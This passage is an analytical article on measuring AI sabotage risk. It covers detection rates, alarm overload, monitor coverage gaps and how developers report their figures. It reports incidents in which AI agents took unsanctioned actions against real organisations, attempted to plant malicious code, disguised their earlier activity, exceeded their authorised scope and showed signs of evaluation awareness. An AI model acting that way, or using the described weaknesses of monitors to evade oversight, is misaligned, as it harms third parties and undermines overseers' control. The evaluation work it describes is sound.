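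A gentler saboteur can do more damage in total because it goes uncaught for longer. One that takes only a single point from each experiment typically lasts 225 experiments, so the company loses 225 points. One that takes three quarters of a point can last all 400, for a loss of 300. An evaluator who tests only one strength of sabotage could therefore miss most of the danger, and should report the worst total over a range of strengths. All these totals assume that the company knows what honest work would have scored.

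Pass@k is the right figure to report for outside attackers who can return under a new name. It also suits a company that repairs the damage from each failed attempt and then gives the same model another task.

If a company tested its monitor against a twenty-step escape and published that row's 1.5% as its risk of sabotage, it would understate the risk of a leak by a factor of about eleven.

### What each figure leaves out

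Per-attempt rates are the easiest figures to compare between companies, because nobody has to guess how often a model would try. But a reader who sees a 2% success rate and doesn't know that the model may get fifty chances will underestimate the risk. The rates are also comparable only if both companies define an attempt the same way. One company may count an hour's work on a single file as an attempt, while the other counts a week-long project with dozens of opportunities.

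Pass@k accounts for repeated attempts. If the success rate per attempt is right, it is an upper limit on the risk from k attempts, whatever the monitors do. But improving the monitoring can't lower it, so a company judged on pass@k alone would have no reason to pay for better monitoring. It also stops distinguishing good safeguards from bad ones in a large deployment, because pass@5,000 is 99.3% even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

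Milletarì and Kundu warn that measuring how often an agent succeeds doesn't replace evaluating how severe its failures are. In a control evaluation, the evaluator also has to judge the severity of each successful sabotage attempt, since leaking one internal memo and leaking the model's weights would each count as one success.

Success before detection fits the threat best, but calculating it takes more than test results. It also requires assumptions about how many attempts the model would make and what the company would do after a detection. The number of attempts matters most when successes and detections are both rare. If s and c are each 0.1%, the risk is 5% over 50 attempts and 43% over 1,000.

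A company's assumption about how it would respond to a sabotage attempt is a prediction about its own conduct. Outsiders should ask for evidence, such as an unannounced drill in which staff have to recognise an attempt and stop the model.

How the attempts are chosen also matters. *Attack Selection Reduces Safety in Concentrated AI Control Settings against Trusted Monitoring*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found that estimated safety falls when a simulated attacker chooses when to act.

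### Can one headline figure serve?

For a single kind of harm, one headline figure can work if the evaluator publishes its inputs alongside it. Without them, very different safeguards can look the same. Suppose each sabotage attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection at one company, and 0.2% and 1% at another. With no limit on attempts, both companies have a 17% chance of a success before the first detection. But if the model can make 20 more attempts before the company responds to that detection, the chance of at least one success rises to 44% at the first company and only 20% at the second, where each extra attempt is much less likely to succeed.

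A single figure for the whole model is harder to defend, because a 17% chance of a leak, a 1.5% chance of an escape and 300 lost percentage points have no common unit. Averaging the probabilities would also mislead, because a schemer would not choose its harm at random. If a company must summarize its results in one line, it should give the highest risk among harms of similar severity and name the harm.

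### A minimum report

The core of a good report is a joint count, which shows for every attempt both whether it caused the harm and whether anybody detected it. An evaluation with 500 sabotage attempts might produce these results:

| Outcome | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Harm did not occur | 50 | 440 | 490 |

The success rate is 2% (10 of 500 attempts). The company detected another 50 attempts (10%) that failed, and the remaining 440 were silent failures. Somebody detected three of the successes afterwards, but that matters only if the company can still undo the harm.

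Readers can also use these counts to see how uncertain the headline figure is. In the long run, the chance of success before detection is the share of decisive attempts that succeeded, here 10 out of 60. The 95% interval for that share runs from 9% to 28%. Only 60 of the evaluator's 500 attempts contain information about which event is likely to come first.

Besides the joint count, readers need at least the following:

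- The number of attempts the evaluator assumed, with the reason for choosing it and the result for a much larger number.
- The response delay, measured in a drill and converted from hours into attempts. That conversion depends on how many copies of the model are running.
- The monitor's false-alarm rate on honest work, and how many alarms the staff can read.
- An interval for every rate. For a rate of zero, this means an upper bound.
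- Results for the worst kind of job and the worst sabotage strategy, next to the average.

The last item can change the conclusion. Suppose that 100 of the 500 attempts involved cloud accounts, and that these produced six of the ten successes and no detections. A saboteur that attacked only cloud accounts would have about a 95% chance of success within 50 attempts. Even if the true detection rate were 3%, the highest plausible rate after 100 attempts without a detection, the chance would be 66%. Whichever group of jobs looks worst will look that way partly by luck, so the evaluator should test that group again with fresh runs before publishing the number as a measurement.

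Evaluators can narrow an interval by adding runs, and they can choose where to add them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A stopping rule based on the usual standard error would end a search for rare sabotage far too early, because that error is zero until sabotage occurs in a run. Adding runs also can't correct an unrepresentative set of jobs.

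### Why review capacity matters

A company can miss a sabotage attempt that its monitor flagged if there are more alarms than its staff can read. Suppose a model makes 100 sabotage attempts in a million tasks, and the monitor flags 10% of the attempts and 1% of the honest tasks. The staff would then get 10 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

If the staff can review 1,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will read about a tenth of all alarms. The chance that a given attempt is both flagged and read is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. With a success rate of 2%, the probability of a success before detection rises from 17% to about 63%.

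| Alarms the staff can review | Effective detection rate | Success before detection in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,500 | 2.5% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 29% |
| All (about 10,000) | 10% | 17% |

At ten minutes per alarm, 1,000 reviews would take about 170 hours, and reviewing all the alarms would take about 1,670 hours. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help almost as much as hiring ten times as many reviewers, because the monitor would raise only about 1,010 alarms.

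A more sensitive monitor can make the company less safe. If engineers lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged 20% of attempts but also 3% of honest tasks, the staff would face about 30,000 alarms and read one in thirty. Effective detection would fall to 0.7%, and the risk would rise from 63% to 70%. Someone who saw only the share of attempts flagged would think the monitor had become twice as good.

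The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because most companies would sort the alarms and read the most suspicious first. If half of the real alarms were among the top 1,000, effective detection would be 5% and the risk 29%. But the calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real attempt they read, which is optimistic. They would see about 999 false alarms for each real one, which could make them less likely to take the real one seriously.

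An AI reviewer can take over much of the reading. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms but also 30% of the real ones. People would then have only about 107 alarms to read, effective detection would be 7%, and the risk would be 22%, down from 63%. The company can rely on that lower figure only if it has measured the 30% rather than assumed that the reviewer is reliable.

Anthropic searched on a far larger scale for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. People spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 700 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents that the company already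 knew about and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a process that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. A better test would be to hide a few hundred staged incidents among the transcripts and count how many the process catches.

An earlier search had failed simply because it left out a set of transcripts that involved internet access. It covered only the roughly 141,000 that Anthropic believed might involve it. The company noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in the omitted set. That incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. No measure of the monitor's accuracy would have revealed the gap, because the scan had never included those transcripts.

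A company should therefore also report its coverage, the share of all model activity that its monitors examine. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. An exact share and a description of the unmonitored activity would be more useful, because a scheming model might be able to find out which work nobody monitors.

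### Counting actions, runs and attempts

AISI published two results in 2026 that show how much a reported figure depends on the unit counted. The models were trying to solve hacking challenges and nobody had told them to sabotage anything, so neither result came from a control evaluation.

The August result comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute gave to seven models. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a maintainer rejected.

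Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, but that isn't a probability, because one run can contain several actions, and an agent that has invented one false identity is more likely to invent a second.

Even the 8% combines models with very different rates. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 8% therefore depends on the mixture of models that AISI tested.

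The interval is probably too narrow as well, because it treats the runs as independent. AISI says the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, so the rate depends on how many runs contained that mistake.

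The incident also shows why a report should count failed attempts separately from detected ones. The maintainer refused the malicious code, but this did not stop the agent, which edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 for similar behaviour.

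In September, AISI reported a simulated test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

Over ten independent runs, Sol's 6.3% success rate gives it a 48% chance of completing at least one attack, and Astra's 29.2% rate gives it a 97% chance. Astra is almost five times as likely as Sol to succeed in a single run, but only twice as likely to succeed at least once in ten, because its chance is already close to 100%. Both ten-run figures assume that nobody intervenes. If overseers detected a failed attack in 10% of runs and stopped the model, the chances would fall to 32% for Sol and 74% for Astra.

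Readers also need to know how many runs each percentage is based on. If AISI had run each model 48 times, which would be enough to produce both percentages, the intervals would be about 2% to 17% for Sol and 18% to 43% for Astra. The difference between the models would still be fairly clear, but neither rate would be precise.

These rates combine how often a model chooses to attack with how often its attacks succeed. A control evaluation assumes the model is willing to attack and measures its ability to succeed. If Sol had started an attack in only one run in eight and completed half of those, its success rate per attempt would be 50%, not 6.3%. An evaluator who used 6.3% for s would then greatly underestimate how often the model could succeed if it tried in every run.

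Evaluators also have to judge what counts as unsanctioned. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI had rewritten the instructions to allow only listed local targets. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

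### Four rates for one model

Between them, AISI and OpenAI have produced four rates for how often GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what it is allowed to do. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's rate for attempts to cheat on hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to complete the task. The highest rate comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack and ran with production safeguards off. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary, explains that the test measures whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible.

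| What the testers counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one in ten independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations | 3% | 25% |
| Completed supply-chain attacks in a simulation | 6.3% | 48% |
| Attempts to cheat on hacking tests | 12.6% | 74% |
| Going beyond the authorised scope in OpenAI's test | 48.2% | 99.9% |

The rates differ by a factor of about 17. They could all be correct, since the testers set different tasks and counted different events. But a company free to choose which rate to publish could make the same model look fairly well behaved or almost certain to misbehave.

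The choice of test can reverse a comparison between two models. GPT-6 Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test, where it went out of scope 0.0% of the time, but much more dangerous in AISI's simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement gave the favourable comparison, while the independent findings appeared only in the accompanying system card.

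OpenAI has since qualified the result. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated the card on 9 September, six days after publication, to explain how the test relates to the model's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. An upper bound next to the 0.0% would have shown part of that uncertainty from the start. With 100 clean runs, for example, the bound would be 3%. It would apply only to tasks like those in the test, so it would not have predicted AISI's 29.2%.

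### When the model always succeeds

Repeated attempts would have made little difference in AISI's latest test, published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, had to take administrative control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, but even at that rate a second attempt would usually be unnecessary.

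A company facing such a model has to notice the attack while it is under way, but the test did not measure detection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team or incident response. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

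The time a model needs then becomes important. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. If a security team had a constant 5% chance per hour of noticing the intrusion, a 15.4-hour run would go unnoticed 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run 11% of the time. Both models have a 100% success rate in AISI's results, yet the faster one would be about four times as likely to finish before anybody noticed. For attacks like this, an evaluator should report how many hours the model takes to succeed and how many hours defenders take to detect and respond.

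### What developers and reviewers publish now

The main published assessments of misalignment risk use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, repeats the rating of "low" and refers readers to the August report for the reasons.

That report splits its verdict into claims, each with its own verbal probability. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from irreversible threats arising in internal use, but only "somewhat likely" if a model had severe, unknown misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. Making separate claims for different threats is a strength, because the claims roughly follow the distinction between kinds of harm. But verbal probabilities are hard to combine or check. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 95%, their estimates of the remaining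 risk differ by a factor of eight.

Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish an overall probability of catastrophe. It would depend mostly on judgement, and a precise number would make it look more certain than it is. These reasons apply less to the underlying measurements, and the August report has a section on evaluations of Anthropic's offline monitoring. To estimate how likely sabotage is to succeed before it is detected, a reader would need detection results from that section and success results for the same attempts.

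A measured detection rate may be too high if the saboteur in the evaluation didn't understand the monitoring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that the models can't exploit gaps in it.

OpenAI publishes more individual rates. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes monitor recall, the share of bad cases that a monitor catches. The trade publication Forkast reports that recall was much lower than for the previous model in adversarial tests. Recall is close to a per-attempt detection rate, but it doesn't measure false alarms or whether anybody acts on a warning. Readers also can't combine it with the out-of-scope rate from a different test, because the joint count has to come from the same attempts.

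OpenAI reports many of its results as comparisons with an earlier model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's November summary that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the same card reports more signs of evaluation awareness and he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but the comparison alone isn't enough to tell, because "similar" could mean that both models misbehaved in one run in ten or in none of a thousand.

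METR's reviews instead assess whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, written in March 2026, examined whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. Such a review can find a missing argument, but if the developer hasn't reported a detection rate, the reviewer's agreement that the risk is low doesn't supply one.

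Access affects what reviewers can add. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an older arrangement and expect different terms next time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

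The dispute over whether AI has doubled the pace of development is easier to follow because it involves a quantity. The Opus 5.5 system card says that Anthropic's measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling. According to thezvi, METR later estimated the acceleration for a newer internal model at about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. Because that range extends well above 2, the estimate can't support a confident claim that the doubling threshold hasn't been crossed.

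thezvi has a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological tests, where scores rise with each model but the company doesn't make clear what score would have triggered stricter rules. A control evaluation should fix that point in advance. If a company would not deploy a model with more than a 5% chance of success before detection, it should publish the 5% before running the test, and say whether the best estimate or the upper end of the interval has to stay below it. In the example with 500 attempts, both are too high.
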